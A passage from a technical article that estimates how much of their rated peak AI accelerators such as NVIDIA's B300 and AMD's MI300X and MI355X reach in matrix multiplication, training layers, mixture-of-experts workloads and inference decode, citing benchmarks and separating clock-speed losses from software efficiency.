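| Intel Gaudi 3 | BF16 | 1,243 | 1,677 | 74% | Bekman |

The two B300 results differ by only 2%, although Jain used a 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 shape and Bekman's script found an unusual one (12,288 × 18,432 × 1,024). This agreement makes roughly 1,750 TFLOP/s a credible figure for short tests with good software.

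Two of the shares depend on disputed peaks. Bekman lists the MI355X at 2,300 TFLOP/s in BF16, which would raise its share to 68%. For Intel's Gaudi 3, Bekman uses the 1,600 MHz clock at which the chip runs. The white paper uses 1,750 MHz and a peak of 1,835 TFLOP/s, which would lower the share to 68%.

Power explains much of the difference between chips in the share of peak they reach. Gaudi 2 has a 600-watt limit and a peak of only 432 TFLOP/s, or 1.4 watts per peak TFLOP/s, compared with 0.7 for the H100. Gaudi 2 can therefore run close to its full clock during heavy multiplication and reach a higher share of its much smaller peak. The B200 has only 0.44 watts per peak TFLOP/s but still reaches 78% of its peak, so this ratio gives a fair comparison only among chips made with similar manufacturing technology.

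### Splitting a shortfall into clock and cycles

With the clock in the log, a tester can divide any shortfall into two parts:

**share of peak = clock ratio × cycle efficiency**

The clock ratio is the average clock speed during the test divided by the clock speed used to calculate the chip's rating. Cycle efficiency is the FLOP the chip did per cycle divided by the most it could do per cycle. Better software mainly raises cycle efficiency, while more power or cooling mainly raises the clock ratio.

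AMD describes how engineers raised the speed of an FP16 matrix-multiplication kernel on the MI355X from 520 to 1,489 TFLOP/s over ten versions. In the final version, the matrix units were busy for 99% of the cycles in the kernel's main loop. The chip's FP16 peak is 2,517 TFLOP/s at its rated clock of 2,400 MHz, so the kernel reached 59.2% of peak. Dividing that by 0.99 implies that the chip ran at 59.8% of its rated clock, or about 1,430 MHz.

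The same design in lower-precision formats gives different clocks:

| Format | Measured rate (TFLOP/s) | Share of dense peak | Cycle efficiency | Implied clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1,489 | 59% | 99% | 1,430 MHz |
| FP8 | 3,257 | 65% | 99.7% | 1,560 MHz |
| MXFP4 (a 4-bit format from the Open Compute Project) | 5,255 | 52% | 92.4% | 1,360 MHz |

The implied clocks could be somewhat too low, because the chip must have run faster to reach the same rate if the kernel is less efficient at the start and end of a multiplication than in its main loop. Even so, programmers have little left to gain in FP16 or FP8. Nearly all of the remaining 35% to 41% gap comes from the clock, probably because of the 1,400-watt power limit.

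Software makes as much difference on NVIDIA's chips. Jain's first kernel for the B300 reached 714 TFLOP/s and the last reached 1,452, which was still 16% below cuBLAS. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) compared two implementations of 64-bit matrix multiplication on an H100, both moving the same amount of data from main memory. The cuBLAS version reached 84.6% of the attainable speed, and a custom version built with NVIDIA's toolkit reached 46.8%.

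When cycle efficiency is low, the next step is finding why the matrix units are waiting. AMD's *Kernel tuning guide* treats a kernel as compute-bound if the matrix units are busy at least about 70% of the time while the memory system is mostly idle. If memory traffic is near its maximum instead, the kernel is bandwidth-bound, and the programmer should look for data that the kernel loads more than once. A kernel can also be latency-bound, meaning its units wait for individual memory requests even though the memory could deliver more data in total.

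Profilers can make a reduced clock look like wasted cycles. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light* documentation warns that some of the tool's theoretical maximums assume the chip's highest clock, which may not be realistic. A kernel that wastes no cycles on a throttled MI355X could therefore appear to reach only 60% of the maximum. NVIDIA's profiler holds the chip at its base clock by default, so percentages from the two tools are not comparable.

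Clock ratio and cycle efficiency also affect each other. A kernel that keeps more units busy draws more power, so the firmware lowers the clock and part of the gain disappears. A kernel that loads the same data twice uses power for the extra memory traffic, which leaves less for arithmetic. Raising cycle efficiency from 80% to 100% will therefore usually speed up a power-limited chip by less than 25%, unless the change also reduces data movement.

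### Why the MI300X reached less than half its peak

Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen tested AMD's MI300X for five months for SemiAnalysis and concluded in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (2024) that its published specifications did not represent the performance a user could expect. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that independent benchmarking measured about 620 TFLOP/s in BF16, 47% of the chip's 1,307 TFLOP/s peak. It attributes the gap to AMD's immature communication and library software.

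*AMD MI300X GPU Performance Analysis* (Ambati and Diep, 2025), a study by two researchers at Celestial AI, gives a similar figure of 45%. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Amd MI300X GPU Performance Analysis Demonstrates High-Performance for Large Language Models* reports their results in more detail. The 45% is an average over FP8, BF16 and FP16. The chip peaked at 50% for matrices of size 4,096 and above, with a slight dip at the largest sizes.

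Ambati and Diep also measured software efficiency, which was 81% in FP8, 85% in FP16 and 80% in BF16. They attributed the rest of the gap to the chip lowering its clock. If software efficiency means the same as cycle efficiency, dividing 45% by the 82% average gives a clock ratio of 55%, or about 1,150 MHz instead of the rated 2,100 MHz.

The clock was therefore the larger problem. The MI300X would have reached 55% of its peak with perfect software at the same clock, and 82% with the same software at the full rated clock. The survey's explanation leaves out the clock, and communication software has no effect on a multiplication that runs on one chip.

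The MI325X provides an independent check because it has the same peak as the MI300X but a power limit of 1,000 watts instead of 750. It was 17% faster in Bekman's script. If 100 watts go to memory and leakage on both chips, the cube-root rule predicts a gain of 11% and proportional scaling predicts 38%. The measured gain falls between the two, as expected if power limits the clock. The two tests used different software versions, and the MI325X has somewhat faster memory.

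Software held the MI300X back badly at first. Bekman measured 450 TFLOP/s with version 6.1 of ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs, and later 668 TFLOP/s with version 6.3, a gain of 49% on the same hardware. An estimate for an MI300X cluster should therefore account for the software version. For a cluster that ran version 6.1, 34% of peak would be more realistic than 51%.

### The 93% figure for NVIDIA chips

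Quantum Zeitgeist also reports that the H100 and B200 sustain "up to 93%" of their peak, well above the 80% and 78% in Bekman's results. On an H100 SXM, 93% of the rated peak is 920 TFLOP/s, which requires a clock of 1,700 MHz even if every matrix unit is busy on every cycle. The highest clock in the test by Pedersen and colleagues was 1,558 MHz.

There are at least three ways to arrive at 93%:

- The test may have used zeros or other easy data. The H100 PCIe card in the NVIDIA forum thread reached just over 700 of its 756 TFLOP/s with zeros, which is 93%.
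- The denominator may be the peak at the actual clock. An H100 that ran at 1,580 MHz and reached 794.5 TFLOP/s would have a cycle efficiency of 93% and still reach only 80% of its rating.
- The denominator may belong to a different product. Quantum Zeitgeist lists an H100 with 94 GB of memory and 3.9 terabytes per second of bandwidth. This matches the H100 NVL, a card version, whose peak is lower than the SXM module's.

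The account has other problems, such as giving the MI300X a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second when AMD rates it at 5.3. The 80% figure is a better basis for estimates because Bekman's script records the matrix shape, software version and number of repetitions, and because the figure agrees with the 80–85% in How To Scale Your Model.

If 93% is a cycle efficiency, the fair comparison is with the MI300X's software efficiency of about 82%, not with the 45% figure. NVIDIA's software would then be ahead by about 11 percentage points, and the rest of the difference between the two companies' chips would come from clock speed.

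A high percentage of peak in another format does not imply a high percentage in BF16 either. The GH200 reached 99% with 64-bit numbers, for which its peak is about a fifteenth of its BF16 peak. In BF16, Bekman's script measured 84% for the GH200.

### When the peak grows faster than memory bandwidth

AMD's MI455X has a peak of 40.26 PFLOP/s in FP4, four times that of the MI355X. According to xpu.pub (2026), its memory bandwidth is only 2.9 times as high, at 23.3 terabytes per second compared with 8.0. A kernel must therefore do 1,730 FLOP for each byte it loads from main memory to reach the MI455X's FP4 peak, up from 1,260 on the MI355X.

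Suppose a kernel is exactly balanced on the MI355X, so that memory delivers data just fast enough for the matrix units to run at their peak. Moved unchanged to the MI455X, it can run at most 2.9 times as fast, which is 73% of the new peak, even at the full rated clock. AMD makes the same point in a post about its FP4 kernels for the MI455X and calls such a kernel "supply-limited".

A kernel can reduce its demand on main memory by doing more arithmetic with each number it loads. It splits the matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's fast internal memory. Multiplying an m × k tile by a k × n tile takes 2mnk FLOP and requires loading (m + n) × k numbers. If m and n both equal t, this comes to t FLOP per number, or about 2t FLOP per byte in FP4. For main memory to keep up with the arithmetic, t must be about 630 on the MI355X and 860 on the MI455X. The t × t running totals have to stay on the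 chip, and they take up almost 90% more space on the MI455X than on the MI355X.

The path that carries data from the chip's shared cache to its compute units improved even less. xpu.pub puts its bandwidth at 1.5 times that of the equivalent path in the older design. Because the compute units can do four times as much arithmetic, each byte that crosses this path must supply data for 2.7 times as many operations.

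AMD added hardware to reduce that traffic. In an ordinary kernel, several compute units each load their own copy of the same tile. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* explains that the new chip can read a shared tile from the cache once and copy it to all the units that need it, which AMD describes as up to four times the bandwidth. Each unit still loads a different tile from the other matrix. If four units share one tile and the two tiles are the same size, the load per unit falls 38%, from 2 tiles to 1.25. The copying happens after the cache, so it does not speed up main memory.

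AMD wrote its FP4 kernels for the MI455X by hand in assembly. The kernels use larger tiles and a hardware unit called the Tensor Data Mover, which fetches data without passing it through the registers. They also arrange the numbers in memory so that every request uses the full width of the connection. A program built with an ordinary compiler will lack these optimizations and may reach a much smaller share of the peak than it did on the MI355X.

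NVIDIA's B300 has the same difficulty. Its FP4 peak is 1.5 times that of the B200, but both have 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The B300 reached only 48% to 52% of peak in FP4, compared with 79% in BF16. Memory is probably not the only cause, because the MI355X's FP4 kernel also reached only 52% of peak while its matrix units were busy 92% of the time.

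## Estimating the rate for transformer training

The B300 reaches its best BF16 rate, about 1,770 TFLOP/s, with the matrix shape that suits it best. A training job must use the shapes its model requires, and it does other work between the multiplications. A training estimate therefore starts with the time for the model's own multiplications and adds the time for everything else.

### From a model's dimensions to its multiplications

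Transformer Engine is NVIDIA's software library for training in low precision. The model in its tutorial has five billion weights and 24 layers. It represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers between layers, which widens to 16,384 inside the feed-forward part of each layer. The chip processes 31 sequences of 512 tokens together, or 15,872 tokens.

Each layer has four weight matrices, called projections. One turns a token's vector into the query, key and value that attention uses to relate it to other tokens, and a second maps attention's result back to 4,096 numbers. The other two widen and narrow the vector in the feed-forward part. NVIDIA timed the four forward multiplications on a B300:

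| Projection | Tokens × inputs × outputs | Trillion FLOP | BF16 time | BF16 rate | FP4 time | FP4 speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 15,872 × 4,096 × 12,288 | 1.60 | 1.071 ms | 1,492 TFLOP/s | 0.392 ms | 2.73 |
| Attention output | 15,872 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.53 | 0.307 ms | 1,735 TFLOP/s | 0.256 ms | 1.20 |
| Feed-forward up | 15,872 × 4,096 × 16,384 | 2.13 | 1.393 ms | 1,529 TFLOP/s | 0.635 ms | 2.19 |
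| Feed-forward down | 15,872 × 16,384 × 4,096 | 2.13 | 1.426 ms | 1,494 TFLOP/s | 0.649 ms | 2.20 |
| All four | | 6.39 | 4.196 ms | 1,523 TFLOP/s | 1.932 ms | 2.17 |

Each projection requires two more matrix multiplications in the backward pass. For a projection Y = XW, with inputs X, weights W and outputs Y, the backward pass receives a matrix dY, which records how the model's error would change with each output. Multiplying dY by the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns swapped) shows how the error would change with each input, which the backward pass uses in the layer below. Multiplying the transpose of X by dY gives the matrix used to correct the weights.

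For the query, key and value projection, the two backward shapes are 15,872 × 12,288 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 15,872 × 12,288. These are the forward shape's three numbers in a different order, so each takes the same 1.60 trillion FLOP. The layer's total is therefore three times the forward total of 6.39 trillion, or 19.17 trillion. As a check, the four matrices hold 201 million weights, and 201 million × 15,872 tokens × 6 FLOP gives the same figure.

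The B300 takes 12.76 milliseconds per layer in BF16, which is equivalent to 1,503 TFLOP/s. That is 67% of its peak, 60% of the GB300's peak and 85% of the best measured rate.

A long run would probably be a little slower. NVIDIA's script warms up with ten repetitions and times 100 more, each lasting about a millisecond, so the firmware may not have finished lowering the clock. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports 1,400 to 1,420 TFLOP/s, or about 63% of peak, for large BF16 multiplications on B300s that had been kept busy for at least eight seconds before measurement.

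### Why FP4 was not six times as fast

The B300's dense FP4 peak is 13,500 TFLOP/s, six times its BF16 peak. With conversion included, the multiplications ran only 1.98 times as fast as in BF16, at 2,971 TFLOP/s or 22% of the FP4 peak. Without conversion, they ran 3.48 times as fast, at 5,094 TFLOP/s or 38% of the peak.

| Format | Peak relative to BF16 | Time per layer in use | Speedup in use | Time without conversion | Speedup without conversion |
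|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 12.76 ms | 1 | 13.10 ms | 1 |
| FP8, one scale per matrix | 2 | 9.15 ms | 1.39 | 6.81 ms | 1.92 |
| FP8, one scale per 32 numbers | 2 | 8.98 ms | 1.42 | 7.16 ms | 1.83 |
| FP4 (NVFP4) | 6 | 6.45 ms | 1.98 | 3.76 ms | 3.48 |

BF16 needs no conversion, so the gap between its two times is measurement noise of about 3%.

FP4's sixfold peak advantage over BF16 fell to 3.48 in the bare multiplications, which reached 38% of peak in FP4 and 65% in BF16. Some of this loss comes from the chip, since even the best FP4 libraries reach only about half of the B300's FP4 peak. Conversion then adds 2.69 milliseconds per layer, 42% of the total time, and cuts the speedup to 1.98.

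Conversion takes so long because four bits hold very little, so the software needs extra steps to keep training accurate. NVFP4 uses one scale for each group of 16 numbers and another for the whole matrix, and setting the second takes an extra pass through memory to find the matrix's largest value. The library then applies stochastic rounding to the gradients, the backward pass's matrices of corrections. A value of 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the errors average out. Before computing the weight corrections, the library also applies a Hadamard transform, which mixes each group of 16 numbers by addition and subtraction so that one very large number does not push the other 15 towards zero. The timings fit this explanation, since conversion added 0.68 milliseconds to the forward multiplications, 0.88 to those for the input gradients and 1.13 to those for the weight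 corrections, the only ones that need the transform.

The speedup also depends on the size of the matrices. The attention output projection, which has the smallest weight matrix of the four, sped up by only 20%. Conversion work grows with the number of entries in the two matrices, but arithmetic grows with the product of all three dimensions, so conversion is a larger share of the work in small multiplications. The Olmo-core developers measured this for FP8 on a B300. With a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the FP8 multiplication alone became faster than BF16 at 4,096 tokens. When they included the time to convert the tokens' data, FP8 needed 16,384 tokens to be faster. With a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and 32,768 tokens, FP8 was four times slower than BF16, even though they had converted the weights in advance.

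Faster conversion to a low-precision format can save more time than faster multiplication. Transformer Engine has a third FP8 method that sets the scale from the largest values in recent steps, so it doesn't have to search the current matrix first. This was the fastest FP8 method, at 7.80 milliseconds per layer. FP4 was only 21% faster, although its peak is three times as high as FP8's.

Better software can recover part of the loss. Hu wrote custom programs for NVIDIA's GB200 that combine conversion with the neighbouring steps of the model, which keeps intermediate results out of main memory. Some of them also use an FP4 format with a scale for every 32 numbers and none for the whole matrix, so the chip can finish converting one piece of the matrix while it is still computing the rest. In training a Llama-type model with eight billion weights, each GPU processed 18,812 tokens per second with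 BF16, 27,622 with Transformer Engine's FP4 and 37,877 with the fastest custom version.

After 160 billion tokens, the training loss (the error that training reduces) was 1.3% higher with Transformer Engine than with BF16, and 6.5% higher with the fastest version. A variant with a Hadamard transform was 2% slower than the fastest version, but its loss was 2.1% higher than BF16's.

### How a little slow work lowers the whole rate

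If different parts of a program run at different speeds, their times add up, and the overall rate follows from the share of the FLOP in each part:

**overall rate = 1 ÷ (share₁ ÷ rate₁ + share₂ ÷ rate₂ + …)**

Suppose 99% of the FLOP run at full speed and 1% run at a hundredth of it. The work then takes 0.99 + 1.00 = 1.99 times as long as it would entirely at full speed, so the overall rate is about half the full speed.

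Real models have shown a more extreme version of this. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, timed one layer of the language model BERT in training on a V100:

| Kind of work | Share of FLOP | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalization and softmax | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Element-by-element work | 0.03% | 13.5% |

The operations in the last two rows account for 0.2% of the FLOP but took 39% of the time, so the chip ran them about 320 times more slowly per FLOP than matrix multiplication. Normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size, and softmax turns attention scores into proportions that add up to one. These steps do only a few operations on each number they read, so memory bandwidth limits their speed, as in the roofline model. The whole layer ran at 61% of the FLOP rate of its matrix multiplications.

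Speeding up only the matrix multiplications therefore has a limited effect. The usual form of this rule is Amdahl's law:

**overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

where p is the share of the time that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. Doubling the speed of BERT's matrix multiplications would make the layer 1.44 times as fast. Infinitely fast matrix units would make it 2.56 times as fast.

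The law also explains most of Hu's results. The model takes 57.9 billion FLOP per token. Attention uses 12.9 billion of these, and the output projection, which scores every token in the vocabulary, uses 3.2 billion. Both stay in BF16, which leaves 72% of the FLOP for FP4. If all the work ran at the same rate in BF16, and FP4 gave NVIDIA's speedup of 1.98 on its part, training would run 1.56 times as fast. Transformer Engine's measured speedup was 1.47.

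That agreement is partly luck. The GB200's FP4 peak is only four times its BF16 peak, compared with six times on NVIDIA's B300. The BF16 run also recomputed more intermediate results instead of saving them, which slowed it and made FP4 look better by comparison.

### The work outside the projections

**Attention** contains two matrix multiplications besides the projections, with a softmax between them. In the five-billion-weight example it takes 0.40 trillion FLOP per layer, 2% of the work in the projections. Its FLOP per token grow with sequence length, so at 8,192 tokens instead of 512 it would add a third to that work.

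The softmax needs one exponential for every pair of tokens, and special units compute these. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues counted the clock cycles that one processing block of a B200 needs for a tile of 128 × 128 pairs. With 128 numbers per token, the two multiplications take 1,024 cycles, and the 16,384 exponentials also take 1,024 at 16 per cycle. On the older H100, the exponentials took the same 1,024 cycles but the multiplications took 2,048, because NVIDIA doubled the speed of the matrix units between the two chips without speeding up the exponential units.

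Zadouri and colleagues reached 1,613 TFLOP/s for attention on the B200, or 71% of peak, by computing some exponentials on the general-purpose cores and overlapping them with the multiplications. This is the best case, and other widely used attention software was slower.

FP4 would shorten the multiplications on that tile to 256 cycles but leave the exponentials at 1,024. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), which adapts this software to FP4, found the same bottleneck. It reports at most 2.13 times the BF16 speed in the forward pass, and only on favourable shapes. The B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200. *FLAMIA* (2026), which describes another low-precision attention program, turns off the workaround on the general-purpose cores in its all-FP8 version for the B300, because it only adds work there.

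**Normalization, activation functions and residual additions** consist almost entirely of moving data to and from memory. An activation function applies a simple curve to each number, and a residual addition adds a block's input to its output. NVIDIA's tutorial calls the time spent on normalization negligible, but *CODA* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) found that these kinds of operations took a nontrivial fraction of the time when training a model with one billion weights on an H100.

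Model size explains the difference between the two. Matrix multiplication per token grows with the square of the vector's width, while this other work grows only in proportion to the width, so the other work takes up a smaller share in larger models.

Counting bytes gives a rough minimum time for these steps in the five-billion-weight example. One copy of the layer's data (15,872 vectors of 4,096 BF16 numbers) is 130 MB, which a B300 reads or writes in 16 microseconds at 8 terabytes per second. If each step loads its inputs from main memory and writes its result back, the forward and backward passes together move about 42 copies per layer. Nearly half of these copies come from the activation function, which works on vectors four times as wide. Moving all 42 takes 0.68 milliseconds, which is 5% of the time the layer's multiplications take in BF16 and 11% of the time they take in FP4.

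Software can avoid much of this traffic by doing the small steps while a multiplication's result is still on the chip. Normalization makes this harder, because the chip must know the size of a token's whole vector before it can rescale any part of it, and one tile holds only a piece. Guo and colleagues solve this by delaying the rescaling. The scale factor is the same for every number in a token's vector, so applying it after the next matrix multiplication gives the same result as applying it before. The chip adds up the squares piece by piece during the first multiplication and applies the factor at the end of the second. Their method covers nearly all of the work outside attention. Ivanov and colleagues made the BERT layer 1.30 times as fast with an earlier version of the same idea and better data layouts.

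**The loss** compares the model's scores for every item in the vocabulary with the token that came next. With a vocabulary of 128,256, the scores for 15,872 tokens fill 4.1 GB, which a B300 reads in half a millisecond. The loss is computed once per step instead of once per layer, so it takes a large share of the time only in small models with large vocabularies.

**The optimizer** applies the corrections to the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, and Olmo-core stores these and the main copy of each weight in FP32. If the gradient is also in FP32, one update reads 16 bytes per weight and writes 12. For the example's 4.8 billion weights, that is 135 GB, which takes 17 milliseconds to move on a B300, compared with 306 milliseconds for the step's BF16 multiplications. Many training jobs add up the corrections from several batches before each update,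 which reduces the update time per batch.

**Waiting for the CPU** can also leave the GPU idle. The server's CPU has to launch every GPU operation, and a launch takes about the same time whether the operation handles 100 tokens or 10,000. The Olmo-core developers note that with small batches the GPU can finish its queued operations before the CPU launches more. A faster GPU makes this more likely, because it shortens the operations but not the launches.

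### Adding up one layer

These pieces give a rate for a whole layer on one chip. The table assumes that attention runs at 1,000 TFLOP/s, well below its best rate, and that the optimizer runs after every batch.

| Work per layer | BF16 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve projection multiplications | 12.76 ms | 6.45 ms |
| Attention, in BF16 | 0.40 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Normalization, activation and residual additions | 0.68 ms | 0.68 ms |
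| Optimizer, one 24th of the update | 0.70 ms | 0.70 ms |
| Total | 14.5 ms | 8.2 ms |

The layer performs 19.57 trillion FLOP including attention, so the BF16 rate is about 1,350 TFLOP/s, or 60% of peak. The layer runs 1.77 times as fast in FP4, compared with 1.98 times for the projections alone. Work outside the projections takes 12% of the time in BF16 and 22% in FP4.

Both totals are optimistic because they assume perfect use of the memory bandwidth and leave out the loss calculation, any recomputation and all communication between chips. An estimator with only NVIDIA's matrix timings could take 60% of the BF16 peak as a ceiling for one B300 training a model like this one.

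### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, several sub-networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward part of a layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses four per token. If the chip processes 2,048 tokens and the router spreads them evenly, each expert receives 2,048 × 4 ÷ 64 = 128 tokens, or rows.

An expert uses each weight 128 times after loading it, compared with 2,048 times for a dense layer with the same number of FLOP per token. The expert's arithmetic intensity is therefore only about 128 FLOP per byte, so memory bandwidth limits a B300 to at most about 1,000 TFLOP/s, less than half its peak.

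The Olmo-core developers measured the effect by splitting one large BF16 multiplication among four or eight experts. The unsplit version and both split versions used the same weights, did the same amount of arithmetic and gave the same results.

| Rows per expert | Not split | Four experts | Eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 TFLOP/s | 4 TFLOP/s | 4 TFLOP/s |
| 16 | 111 | 67 | 68 |
| 128 | 854 | 520 | 548 |
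| 256 | 1,126 | 1,086 | 1,085 |
| 1,024 | 1,381 | 1,306 | 1,298 |
| 4,096 | 1,401 | 1,335 | 1,331 |
| 16,384 | 1,412 | 1,186 | 1,184 |

All three versions slow down as the number of rows falls because each weight is used in fewer operations per load, as the roofline model predicts. Below 256 rows, the split versions also drop to about 60% of the unsplit version's speed. Memory bandwidth cannot explain this further slowdown, because at 128 rows it would allow nearly twice the speed the split versions reached. The overhead of scheduling several small matrices is a more likely cause.

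The decline in the last row comes from the power limit, which lowers the clock on very large grouped multiplications.

If a chip processes 4,096 tokens, an ordinary dense layer runs at about 1,400 TFLOP/s. If each token instead goes to four of 64 experts, each expert gets 256 rows and the rate falls to about 1,090 TFLOP/s. With 128 experts, each gets 128 rows and the rate falls to between 520 and 550 TFLOP/s.

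Large training jobs avoid most of this loss by spreading the experts over many GPUs. If 32 GPUs each hold four of the 128 experts, every expert receives tokens from all 32 GPUs, which brings its share back up to 4,096 rows, but the tokens have to travel between chips. In Olmo-core's mid-sized and large training runs, each GPU handles roughly 16,000 to 96,000 rows. Split over 16 experts, that is 1,000 to 6,000 rows each, and at those sizes the grouped multiplication reaches about 90% or more of the unsplit speed.

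Routers do not spread tokens evenly among experts, which also reduces speed. With the total number of rows fixed, the median rate fell from about 96% to 89% of the balanced rate as the load became concentrated on fewer experts.

An older method avoids uneven shapes by giving every expert room for 25% more rows than the average and multiplying the empty rows too. It was faster than the grouped method up to 256 rows per expert and slower at 512 and above. At 8,192 rows it took 29% longer in short tests but only 6% longer under sustained load, so a short benchmark alone would have overstated the difference.

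FP8 also helps experts less than it helps large dense layers. With 2,048 rows for each of 16 experts and 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrices, it ran 1.43 times as fast as BF16, including conversion. With 1,536 × 1,536 matrices, it ran at only 0.55 times the speed of BF16. Olmo-core also keeps the experts' weight corrections in BF16 because the FP8 versions its developers tried were slower. If two of the three multiplications per projection run 1.43 times as fast and the third stays in BF16, the three together run only 1.25 times as fast.

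### Alternating heavy and light work

Adding up the times of separate operations assumes that one operation does not change the speed of the next. But on a chip with little power to spare, the order of the operations can matter. Schultheis, Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026), in *One Simple Trick for Improving the Performance of Energy-Limited Local Inference*, noticed this on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer, whose fan kept speeding up and slowing down while it trained a model.

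The model was Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. It uses vectors of only 896 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000, so its output projection alone has 136 million entries. The output stage of each step therefore consisted of a very large multiplication, then the memory-bound loss calculation, then two more large multiplications.

Schultheis and colleagues think that the large multiplications pushed the chip to its power or temperature limit, so the firmware lowered the clock. The chip drew little power during the loss calculation, but by then the multiplications had finished and the spare power could not speed them up. They split the output stage into pieces of 16 sequences instead of handling all 64 at once. The chip then alternated between short bursts of arithmetic and short memory-bound steps, and its power draw became much steadier.

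Training time fell 20%, from 20 minutes 45 seconds to 16 minutes 30 seconds. Energy measured at the wall socket fell from 57 to 49 watt-hours. Average power rose from 165 to 178 watts, as expected if the chip had previously been slowing down and then leaving part of its power budget unused.

A test program with the same pattern (multiplication, softmax, multiplication) sped up by 15% when its work was split into two pieces and by 22% with 16. Beyond 16 pieces, the overhead of launching more outweighed the gain.

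The effect nearly vanished on an L40S, a server card with better cooling. The best setting, four pieces, cut the time for one round of the test program from 796 to 776 milliseconds, or 2.5%, and the paper puts the gain on server hardware at 1% to 2%. Filling the matrices with zeros, which draw less power, reduced the gain to 0.7%. That fits the power explanation, because the card was then further from its power limit. In an estimate for a data-centre GPU, a gain this size is smaller than the other uncertainties.

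The cause is less certain in the Spark results, because Schultheis and colleagues say they could not fully separate throttling due to heat from throttling due to the power limit. When the chip did the work in one piece, it ran about 10 °C cooler on average and its temperature varied more. Its slower speed despite the lower temperature points towards the power limit, but brief hot spots could still have made the firmware throttle the chip.

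The gain also persisted with zeros on the Spark, where it was 22.5%. If the comparison run also used zeros, power cannot fully explain the gain there. Logging the firmware's reason for each clock drop would help settle the question, as would repeating the test with stronger cooling at the same power limit.

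## Estimating the rate for inference

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, which processes the whole prompt at once, and memory bandwidth limits decode, which writes the answer one token at a time. According to *FengHuang* (2025), decode reads roughly 100 times as much data per FLOP as prefill for the Qwen3 model. An estimator therefore has to work out the rate for each phase separately before combining them.

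### Prefill

The article *How fast can an LLM go?* works through an example with Llama 3, a dense model with 69.3 billion weights, on two H100s in FP8. At two FLOP per weight per token, a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes 142 trillion FLOP, and attention adds about 3 trillion. The two chips have a combined peak of 3,958 TFLOP/s, so prefill takes at least 37 milliseconds.

A more realistic estimate uses the best measured matmul rate. Bekman's script reached 73% of the FP8 peak on the H200, which has the same matrix units as the H100. At that rate, processing the prompt takes about 50 milliseconds. Prefill can be slower for a mixture-of-experts model, because each expert receives only a few of the prompt's tokens and its computation may become memory-bound.

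### The decode limit

In each decode step, the chip reads every weight from memory once and produces one token for each sequence (each answer in progress). Suppose a model has P weights of b bytes each, and the chip serves a batch of B sequences.

1. Reading the weights takes P × b ÷ bandwidth seconds.
2. The arithmetic in the step is 2 × P × B FLOP.
3. Dividing the second by the first gives a rate of 2 × B × bandwidth ÷ b, and P cancels out.

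Dividing by the chip's peak gives the limit:

**share of peak = batch size × 2 × bandwidth ÷ (bytes per weight × peak FLOP/s)**

For an H100 with BF16 weights and one sequence, that is 2 × 3.35 ÷ (2 × 989), or 0.34%. FP8 gives the same answer. The share rises in proportion to batch size, to 2.7% with eight sequences and 22% with 64. At about 295 sequences, the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads.

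Until computation takes longer than reading the weights from memory, adding users barely slows generation. A model with eight billion weights occupies 16 GB in BF16, which an H100 reads in 4.8 milliseconds. The H100 can therefore generate about 209 tokens per second for one user, or for each of 100 users.

The weights and the arithmetic can use different formats. In *Optimizing ATOM and vLLM-ATOM for High-Interactivity Inference* (2026), AMD engineers Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe serving software that stores weights in four bits but, for mixture-of-experts layers handling fewer than 256 tokens, keeps the other inputs in BF16. On an H100, four-bit weights with BF16 arithmetic would raise the single-sequence limit to 1.4% of the BF16 peak and lower the balance point to about 74 sequences.

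### Reading the stored keys and values

Weights are not the only data that decode reads. For every token so far, attention keeps a key and a value vector in each layer, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the KV cache, and each sequence has its own. In the Llama example it takes 164 KB per token in FP8, or 252 MB for a sequence of 1,536 tokens. The step time becomes:

**time per step = (bytes of weights + batch size × KV-cache bytes per sequence) ÷ bandwidth**

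The table applies this to the two H100s, and the share of peak includes attention's arithmetic. The sequences in the last three rows nearly fill the chips' 160 GB of memory, so fewer fit when they are longer.

| Sequences | Tokens stored for each | Data read per step | Time per step | Total tokens per second | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,536 | 70 GB | 10.4 ms | 96 | 0.35% |
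| 64 | 1,536 | 85 GB | 12.7 ms | 5,020 | 18% |
| 64 | 8,192 | 155 GB | 23.2 ms | 2,760 | 11% |
| 16 | 32,768 | 155 GB | 23.2 ms | 690 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 131,072 | 155 GB | 23.2 ms | 170 | 2.1% |

Attention's arithmetic also grows with the length of the sequence, but the rate stays low because the model does only 16 FLOP for each byte of KV cache it reads. In FP8, an H100 needs about 590 FLOP per byte to keep its matrix units busy.

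*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that AI agents with long contexts dominate production traffic. In the agent sessions that NVIDIA (2026) describes for a new benchmark, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. At 200,000 tokens, the Llama model would read 33 GB of KV cache per sequence per step, though many newer models store less per token.

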